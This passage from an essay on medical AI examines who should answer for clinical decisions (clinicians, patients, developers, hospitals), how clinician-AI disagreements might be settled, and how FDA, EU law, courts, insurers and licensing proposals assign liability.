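Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make the case for the clinician in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI already matches or beats doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. Deciding what to do next is different, they argue, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Going by the account in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), their argument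 has five steps:

1. Many patients differ from the people in clinical trials, or want something the trials didn't measure.
2. Good care therefore sometimes departs from the technically correct answer.
3. Someone must answer for that departure.
4. A clinician who will have to answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.
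5. The clinician's lasting role is therefore accountability, which means "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows".

They add that this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends doesn't own the decision.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a doctor's stake can make the doctor more careful but isn't the same as the patient's. Suppose a doctor expects 49 times as much trouble from missing a cancer as from ordering a needless biopsy, and so recommends a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer is above 2%. A patient who thinks a missed cancer is only 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy has a threshold of 10%. If the probability is 5%, the doctor will recommend a biopsy that the patient has good reason to refuse.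 Heckerman knew about this problem, which is why he asked Nathwani to ignore the fear of lawsuits when giving his utilities.

A person can also sometimes answer for a decision without making it. A senior surgeon can answer for a trainee's operation because the surgeon judged the trainee ready and supervised the work. Similarly, a doctor can answer for choosing the insulin software, the target and the maximum dose. But answering for those choices is less than answering for every dose, so someone else has to answer for the rest.

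The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists accountability as one of physicians' five lasting responsibilities, along with preserving trust, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing technology and training future doctors. The AMA leaves open which tasks could move to other staff, patients or software. Under its framework, patients "define value", physicians lead, policymakers create the right conditions, and developers build the technology. Developers should make trustworthy products, but the framework gives them no duty to answer when a product harms someone. It also offers little argument for leaving that duty with physicians, beyond predicting that patients will continue to rely on them for it.

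The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, reached a similar position in a 2026 paper that its Board of Regents approved, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). epocrates reports that the college wants autonomous AI to be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always able to bring in a clinician.

### Blame without control

Philosophers often hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Carelessness doesn't excuse failing either condition. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) applies these conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise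 blood pressure.

A doctor using the system would decide whether to follow its advice, but wouldn't control how the system reached it and often couldn't find out how it did. Habli and his co-authors think this leaves the doctor with two bad options. Working out the treatment independently makes the software nearly useless, and accepting the advice blindly means giving up control and understanding.

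Doctors rely on blood tests every day without knowing much about the chemistry. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI with drugs and devices, which doctors can use responsibly if they understand the evidence for them. But a blood test gives the doctor one fact to combine with others, whereas an AI's treatment recommendation has already combined them. Better explanations may not help much. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that systems will keep growing too complex for their users to understand, however clear the information that comes with them.

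Doctors should answer for the AI errors they could have noticed. Hospital records don't capture every loss of fluid, so AI Clinician might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. A doctor who gave it anyway would deserve blame. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe a harder case, in which a diabetes program is less accurate for some ethnic groups and the doctor doesn't know. The developer could have measured that difference and the hospital could have asked about it, so both should answer for it.

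The blame may still fall on the doctor. Lawton and his co-authors call such a doctor a "liability sink", after the heat sinks that draw unwanted heat away from a machine. They compare the doctor to the driver of a partly automated car. They report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, leaving the driver in charge with no time to act. Doctors also blame themselves for errors, sometimes to the point of serious mental illness. Learning from a mistake can help them recover, but learning is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made the mistake.

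A doctor who has time to overrule the software may still have good reasons not to. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) imagines an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's warning could lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable for the delay if the AI is right. The doctor has the authority to make either choice but faces much worse consequences for wrongly rejecting the warning than for wrongly accepting it.

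Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins says that expecting doctors to understand and apply AI perfectly on their own is "like expecting pilots to also design their own aircraft — while they're flying it" (quoted in Medical Economics). Most researchers still hold the doctor responsible. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, 13 papers left responsibility with the clinician, and only two pointed out that much of the influence over decisions had moved to vendors, developers and the people who design hospital workflows.

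### The patient

There are two main arguments for giving patients authority. The first is that patients live with the outcome and usually know best how bad each possible outcome would be for them. This supports letting patients A and B set their own values for *B* and *H*. The second is informed consent. A competent adult can refuse any treatment, even one that would save their life, so a doctor's decision has never been completely final. Patient A can therefore refuse treatment even though their own values for *B* and *H* favour it.

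The patient isn't answerable to anyone for the result under either argument. At a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease, A and B can each choose well and still have a bad outcome. Their doctor should have to explain where the 15% came from, whether another test was worth having, and whether anyone asked what the patient wanted. A doctor who can explain all this has not made a mistake, even if the outcome is terrible.

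Patients can't always use their authority to decide. Someone with suspected meningitis may be too ill to answer questions, and waiting for an answer could kill them. Doctors should then do what nearly everyone would want. If a patient has lost the capacity to decide but there is time to ask a relative, the relative can choose, but should follow the patient's values rather than their own.

A patient's right to refuse treatment also doesn't imply a right to demand it. If antibiotics do nothing for a viral infection, then *B* is zero however much the patient wants them, and the treatment threshold is *H* / (*H* + 0), or 100%, for any patient who minds the side effects at all. Taking the pills might reassure the patient, which is a real benefit, but unnecessary antibiotics also make infections harder to treat in other people, who haven't agreed to take that risk.

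The patient has no authority over the diagnosis itself, either. B can decline treatment at a 15% probability, but can't make the probability 5%.

Patients also vary in how much of the decision they want to make:

- In *Involving Patients in Weighting Benefits and Harms of Treatment in Parkinson's Disease*, 45% of 212 patients preferred to take the lead in choosing treatment, 30% preferred an equal partnership, and 25% preferred the doctor to lead.
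- In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, 83% of 406 people with chronic diseases in Ethiopia agreed that their care provider should make the important decisions.
- In *Needs and concerns of transgender individuals regarding interdisciplinary transgender healthcare*, an online survey, 96.5% of 402 respondents wanted to be in charge of decisions about their treatment.

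These groups differ in many ways besides the illness or treatment, and the surveys asked different questions. The Ethiopian figure may be too high because people tend to agree with survey statements, and 87% also agreed that they follow their provider's advice even when they think it is wrong. Still, the range is wide enough that no rule about who decides would suit everyone. Patients can keep the authority to decide and use it to ask the doctor to choose.

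### The system and its makers

The case for giving an AI system authority rests on better results and wider access. If AI alone does better than AI with a doctor's review, as the *JAMA* essay predicts, insisting on that review harms patients. Patients who struggle to see a clinician may get no decision at all without AI, as was true for many of the young people in the retinopathy trial.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) objects that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and take responsibility, and that AI does none of these, so a clinician's accountability can't pass to it. Even if this is right, it only shows that the system can't be accountable. A pacemaker can decide when to stimulate the heart without understanding moral norms, and its manufacturer and the patient's cardiologist can answer for what it does.

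Responsibility is easier to assign for a pacemaker than for medical AI, because pacemaker software behaves predictably within narrow limits. Habli and colleagues want AI developers and safety engineers to share moral accountability, but they concede that nobody involved with a system like AI Clinician fully has the control and understanding that accountability requires. The developer may never see the patient, the hospital may not understand the model, and the doctor may understand neither the model nor its training data. If each can shift responsibility to the others, the patient may not get an answer from any of them.

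One way to prevent this is to assign the duties before anyone uses the system. The developer could answer for its accuracy and built-in thresholds, and the hospital for choosing it, monitoring it and removing the clinician's review. Habli and his co-authors recommend continually updating the safety evidence after a system goes into use, which could help developers and hospitals find faults they couldn't have foreseen.

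Companies and hospitals also have something to lose, so Parsons and Rodman's point about a system with no stake doesn't apply to them. But a company that loses money when its product fails has reason to care mostly about the product's average performance and the cases likely to cost the most. It has less reason than a family doctor to care how a particular patient feels about the result a month later. A hospital that lets a system decide alone should therefore provide a person who can explain the decision to the patient and change it.

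### When the clinician and the AI disagree

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) criticises three common proposals for settling disagreements: the doctor should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another doctor. Its example is a 75-year-old with sudden breathlessness, a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. An imaginary AI called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient closely without drugs. The patient has had a bad experience with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding.

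Some philosophers think the doctor should defer to the AI. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, for example, argue that this is reasonable even when both are equally confident, because the AI has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and her co-authors reply that the doctor and the AI have different evidence. PE-TER can compare the patient with thousands of others, while Dr Parker can see how ill the patient looks and hear what worries them. High accuracy is also a weaker reason to defer on treatment than on diagnosis, since there may be no single correct treatment to compare the AI's recommendation with.

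The second proposal resembles rules in the EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization, which require that people be able to override an AI. Pozzi and her co-authors object that such rules don't specify when a doctor should override it. They mention the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster in England, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They found little research on similar accidents in medicine, so the example shows that overriding a computer can be dangerous, but not how often doctors harm patients by doing so.

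Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose asking a second doctor whenever the AI contradicts the first. Pozzi and her co-authors worry that this would delay treatment, and that the second doctor might disagree with both the first doctor and the AI. The delay matters less in their example than they suggest, because a patient stable enough for monitoring can probably wait for a phone call. Their stronger objection is that the rule does nothing when the doctor and the AI agree and are both wrong.

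Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 18 of every 100 cases and are both wrong in 1. If they tend to make errors on the same cases, they might disagree in only 10 and both be wrong in 5. A hospital that seeks a second opinion only when they disagree would then request fewer opinions but miss five times as many shared errors. It could catch some of these by also sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second doctor.

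Pozzi and her co-authors reject using one standard procedure for every disagreement. They would first ask whether the dispute is about the evidence, how much weight to give it, or values. They also point out that Dr Parker could learn from PE-TER without following its recommendation, perhaps by prescribing a short course of blood thinners. That may be a good idea, but being a compromise doesn't make a treatment better, and this one has its own risks and benefits, which the patient may or may not find acceptable.

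### Facts and values in the same case

Some invented numbers for this patient show who should settle which part of the dispute. Suppose PE-TER and Dr Parker agree that full treatment would prevent 3 serious clots in every 100 patients like this one. PE-TER estimates that it would cause 4 major bleeds. Dr Parker thinks the patient's history makes 9 more likely. Treatment is worthwhile if the clots it prevents matter more to the patient than the bleeds it causes:

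| The patient thinks a serious clot is... | If treatment causes 4 bleeds | If treatment causes 9 bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| as bad as a major bleed | Monitor | Monitor |
| twice as bad | Treat | Monitor |
| five times as bad | Treat | Treat |

Whether the right figure is 4 or 9 is a factual question, so whoever has the best evidence should settle it. The patient's fear of bleeding and Dr Parker's seniority are not evidence about the figure. Settling it might mean checking whether PE-TER had the record of the earlier bleed, or calling a specialist in blood clots. The patient should decide how bad a clot is compared with a bleed, however accurate PE-TER or Dr Parker is.

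It may be quickest to ask the patient first. In the top and bottom rows, the patient's answer makes the factual dispute irrelevant, so nobody needs to defer, overrule or call anyone. Only the patient in the middle row needs somebody to work out which estimate is right. In the original example, Dr Parker considers the patient's worries but still makes the choice. That could easily go wrong for someone who dreads another bleed but dreads a fatal clot far more.

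PE-TER makes this harder by reporting only a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a system could instead predict what would happen under each option, or discuss the options with both the doctor and the patient. The doctor would still make the final decision but would understand it better, so it would be fairer to hold the doctor responsible for it. This proposal is close to what Heckerman wanted from pathologists' reports.

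### What patients and doctors want

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries in 2023. One question asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were about equally accurate:

| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Both, with doctors making the final decision | 72.9% |
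| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both, with AI making the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Nearly 80% therefore wanted a doctor to have the final say. But the question assumed that the AI and the doctor were equally accurate, so it doesn't show what patients would want if AI were clearly better. Elsewhere in the survey, 43% said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. That share was 50% among people in very good health and 26% among those in very poor health, who are more likely to face such a decision. The question about final decisions also didn't include the patient as a possible decision-maker. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but it means the answers don't show that doctors should choose the treatment.

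Patients also seem to want someone who can give reasons. In the same survey, 70% chose an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow over a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't. Patients in smaller studies also favoured doctors. In the focus groups of *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, nearly everyone would choose a clinic that used AI to investigate possible multiple sclerosis, as long as doctors made the final diagnosis. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, found that most cancer patients preferred doctors using AI, but some would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

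Doctors are even more united. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, in which 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none thought AI should manage routine decisions without oversight. The survey shows what doctors would accept, but people are rarely the best judges of whether they should keep their authority.

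Few surveys ask what patients would do when a doctor and an AI disagree. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) reports an experiment that did, in which 1,606 American adults were randomly assigned to read one of four versions of an imaginary lung scan. A low-risk reading described a 7 mm lump with a 1–2% chance of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. A medium-risk reading described a 9 mm lump with a 5–15% chance and recommended a more detailed scan immediately.

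| Radiologist's reading | AI's reading | Chose the immediate scan | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | None | 37% | 4.57 |
| Low risk | Low risk | 37% | 4.55 |
| Low risk | Medium risk | 52% | 4.01 |
| Medium risk | Low risk | 64% | 4.63 |

The last two groups saw the same pair of readings and differed only in which one came from the radiologist. More people chose the immediate scan when the worrying reading was the radiologist's, so they seem to have given the radiologist's opinion more weight than the AI's. But the AI's warning still raised the share choosing the immediate scan from 37% to 52%.

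That rise could be reasonable, since a second reading of 9 mm is some evidence that the lump is bigger. The obvious next step would be to measure it again, but the participants couldn't request that. Their opinion of the radiologist is harder to justify. Participants whose radiologist was less worried than the AI rated the radiologist 6.8 out of 10 as a provider, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups, even though they didn't know which reading was correct.

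Reactions also depended on people's general attitudes to medical care. Maximisers, 40% of the sample, agreed especially strongly with a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI. Minimisers, 19% of the sample, agreed with that radiologist less than people in the middle did, but didn't agree significantly more with one who recommended less testing than the AI. A radiologist who wants good ratings therefore has a reason to follow an AI's warning, even when the patient would rather wait and the radiologist thinks waiting is safe.

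## Whom do regulators and courts hold responsible?

Regulators decide which medical AI systems a company may sell and what evidence the company needs, and courts decide who pays if a patient is harmed. Some of their rules depend on whether a system gives a probability, a recommendation or a diagnosis, and others depend on the kind of data it uses or who reads the result.

### Which software does the FDA regulate?

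In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as the patient's symptoms, test results or published guidelines.
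- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The condition about supporting a professional's decision comes closest to Heckerman's rule. The FDA thinks a list of options meets this condition, but a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction doesn't. The agency's 2022 guidance also excluded risk scores, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA removed that exclusion in January 2026.

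The FDA also made an exception for single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This is a policy rather than an exemption in law, so the FDA could change its mind. These are some of its examples:

| Output | Largely free of FDA oversight | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|---|
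| Probability | Risk of future heart disease or stroke | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommended tests | A ranked list based on symptoms | Follow-up tests based on a series of heartbeat measurements |
| Differential diagnosis | Based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Based on an image |
| Single diagnosis | Based on the same information, if the alternatives are "highly improbable" | A definitive diagnosis based on an image or heart tracing |

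Suppose a program uses a patient's symptoms and blood tests to estimate an 85% probability of mononucleosis and a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease. It could list both diseases without counting as a medical device. If it reported only mononucleosis, it probably would count as one, because a disease with a 15% probability is hardly "highly improbable". In this case, American law roughly follows Heckerman's rule.

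But the FDA gives no number for "highly improbable", and the National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Even a 2% probability of bacterial meningitis is too high to ignore, because it is about ten times the treatment threshold in the earlier example.

Whether a program counts as a medical device often depends more on the type of data it takes in than on the type of output it produces. Pathfinder would probably have been exempt, because a pathologist looked at the slide and typed in the features. A program that found the same features in a photograph and calculated the same probabilities would be a device.

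The FDA also considers urgency, and assumes that a doctor making a time-critical decision can't properly review the software's reasoning. A program for the emergency patient with chest pain would therefore be a device whether it reported a diagnosis of reflux or a 5.57% risk of death or cardiac arrest.

The condition that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation can be hard to meet. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests what to do after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because the doctor can't see which information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors mattered most.

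However, the condition covers only what the software allows doctors to do, so a company can meet it with a clear explanation that doctors have no time to read. The doctor is then legally responsible for a judgment that the software may have largely made.

Hospitals also use software that the FDA hasn't reviewed. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an independent study. It had no FDA clearance, so only the hospitals checked it. The FDA's current guidance lists sepsis alarms as devices.

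### What does an autonomous device have to show?

The retinopathy system needed FDA authorisation because it analyses photographs and works without a clinician. Its maker got that authorisation after the trial with 900 people. A language model that suggests diagnoses to doctors from written notes might reach hospitals without any trial.

This difference makes sense if doctors catch most of the language model's mistakes. But the experiment in Pakistan suggests that even trained doctors miss some of them, so a doctor's review can't always replace evidence about the software.

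The FDA may come to rely less on this distinction. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers devices built on language models. Under the approach the paper describes, the FDA would judge risk by how strongly the software directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of the agency's examples. A heart-risk score is less directive than strong advice to go to an emergency department. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a strongly worded instruction would not make it less directive.

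The FDA would also test whether a system reports its uncertainty accurately, and would treat false confidence as a safety failure. A system couldn't pass just by being cautious, because sending everyone to the emergency department would count as harm.

None of this is policy yet. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal rules could be months or years away, and the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. Groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

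### What does European law require?

The EU has no exemption like the American one for risk scores. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information, including probabilities, for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs an outside body's assessment before sale.

The EU's AI Act will also require makers to design each device so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for signs that they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Hospitals will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

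None of this requires a doctor to approve every result. Vara's software could still report clearly normal mammograms on its own if people monitored it and could stop it.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed several of the Act's deadlines. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reports that the date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

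Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions for decisions that use health data require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. They also require safeguards, which usually include a way to have a person reconsider the decision.

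A probability can count as a decision under this rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing this score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that automatically refuses a scan to anyone with a cancer probability below 10%. Heckerman's distinction between a probability and a decision holds only if somebody really considers what to do with the number.

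The EU's new Product Liability Directive will change the rules on compensation for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. An injured patient won't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

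Proving that a probability was defective could still be hard. Suppose a program gives patient B a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease, and B declines treatment but turns out to have it. The program may have been perfectly calibrated. To show otherwise, B would need to know how often other patients given the same figure had the disease, and perhaps only the maker has those records. The disclosure rule is therefore especially valuable for software that reports probabilities.

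The directive covers products, not doctors' advice, so if B's doctor never mentioned the 15%, B would normally have to sue the doctor or hospital under national law.

### Can a doctor be liable for following or rejecting AI?

In a negligence case, a patient usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm. That standard still applies when a doctor uses AI advice, so a doctor can be liable for following bad advice and isn't necessarily negligent for rejecting good advice. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) notes that courts may begin to expect competent doctors to use AI as it becomes more common.

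Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that under these rules, doctors are safest from liability when they give standard care, whatever the AI recommends. This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and to ignore its advice when a patient needs non-standard care.

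The law on consent gives patients' values more weight. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled for Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes whose doctor hadn't warned her about a risk posed by vaginal birth. UK doctors must now tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Many US states have similar rules.

A doctor who told patient A only that mononucleosis was likely might therefore be liable for not mentioning the 15% probability of Hodgkin's and the option of treatment, partly because A would have chosen treatment. Patient B would have declined it anyway, so B would find it much harder to show that the omission caused harm.

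Experiments give some idea of how jurors might react to AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, had 1,334 people read about a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care:

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
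|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who rejected a correct AI warning looked worse than those who had no AI, but agreeing with the AI did little to protect radiologists. Those who fear lawsuits therefore have another reason to follow AI warnings.

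In the brain-bleed case, when participants learned that half of the AI's positive results were wrong, they no longer held its warning against the radiologist. In the cancer case, learning the error rate had an effect small enough to be chance. Hospitals that record their software's false alarms might help both their patients and any doctors who are sued.

An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of doctors who follow unusual AI advice than Price and his co-authors feared.

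These participants didn't hear from lawyers or expert witnesses, or discuss the case with other jurors. The experiments also didn't vary whether the doctor had asked what the patient wanted, so they can't show whether asking would protect a doctor.

There are still few court rulings to compare with these results. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes lawsuits over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Two patients had strokes after injuries to an artery, and one says the system misreported the position of the instruments. The parent company of TruDi's maker says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected the maker's attempt to keep parts of some documents hidden, but it did not decide who was at fault.

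### Do developers and hospitals pay?

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence, and possibly for its own carelessness in choosing or monitoring software. An American patient can also sue the developer over a defective product, but courts have often doubted whether software counts as a product. A manufacturer can sometimes defend itself by showing that it adequately warned the doctor. The developer of an exempt program is especially well placed to shift blame to the doctor, since the exemption depends on the doctor being able to review the program's advice.

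Contracts can shift the cost again by requiring the hospital to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues, even though the hospital can't inspect or change the model. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the AMA criticises such clauses in its October 2026 liability framework, which divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems.

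Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, describes a related AMA proposal from the same month that would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This sensibly ties responsibility to control, but the proposal isn't binding.

In November the AMA went further. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws that protect doctors from liability when they decline to use AI or follow its recommendations. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

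Laws that protect doctors who reject an AI's advice could leave some injured patients without compensation. Suppose an AI correctly warns of a cancer and the doctor dismisses the warning without looking at the scan. The patient couldn't recover money from the AI's maker, because the AI wasn't defective, and the law might also block a claim against the doctor. A narrower rule could protect only doctors who had a reasonable basis for rejecting the advice.

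Congress hasn't settled the question either. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would convene a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability.

Some makers of autonomous systems have accepted liability voluntarily. The company behind the retinopathy system has said it takes responsibility for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended, and it has said it has malpractice insurance. Doctronic has also said it got malpractice insurance for its AI prescription renewals.

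A system with one task and a known error rate is easier to insure. The retinopathy trial gave an insurer a reasonable estimate of how many cases the system would miss. A company selling a general chatbot doesn't know which diseases its users will ask about, let alone what the mistakes will cost.

### Can an insurer leave the decision to AI?

Insurers can affect a patient's care without making a diagnosis. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. AI can still help with the review. Arizona and Texas have passed laws with similar aims, and the AMA has adopted a policy that coverage decisions involving AI need a physician's review, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New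 AMA Policies Assert*.

These laws put a person in charge of refusals, but they don't guarantee that the person sees the right information. In Humpherys and Jones's chest-pain example, a doctor who saw only the code for reflux might refuse the scan, just as the automated rule did, because the code leaves out the 30% probability of a dangerous cause. Humpherys and Jones would base coverage on the patient's overall risk and on a threshold that accounts for the consequences of refusing care.

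A Minnesota lawsuit may show how much an algorithm can influence insurance coverage. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to stop paying for patients who still needed rehabilitation or nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a federal court ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over some documents about the program and how its staff used it, but didn't rule on the allegations.

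### Should AI have a medical licence?

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI in a 2026 *JAMA* article. They think such systems are urgently needed because of a shortage of doctors, according to IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). They also argue that the FDA's rules for drugs and devices are "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", as quoted in Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). A few months after the article appeared, Wachter and Emanuel argued publicly about keeping doctors involved.

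A related 2025 proposal by Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra would license AI systems and make liability depend partly on the licence. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable when a system had a restricted licence or performed a higher-risk task. Developers would become liable as the system gained autonomy on lower-risk tasks. Regulators could suspend or revoke a licence and would publish a list of models they had sanctioned.

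Licensing fits a general-purpose system better than approval for one narrow use, and the FDA's discussion paper cites the *JAMA* proposal. But a licensed model could see far more patients than a licensed doctor. A doctor who makes a serious error with 1% of 2,000 patients a year affects 20 people, while a model with the same error rate and 5 million patients would affect 50,000. A board that waits for individual complaints could act far too slowly, although the larger number of patients should make a fault easier to detect.

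AMA (2026) includes a resolution asking the association to oppose independent licences for AI "providers". Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, state licensing boards have traditionally regulated that work.

A restricted licence could also make a clinician liable for decisions they can't adequately supervise. A doctor who had to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each. Regulators could limit the number of cases per supervisor, or make the developer and hospital liable once the workload leaves no time for a proper review.
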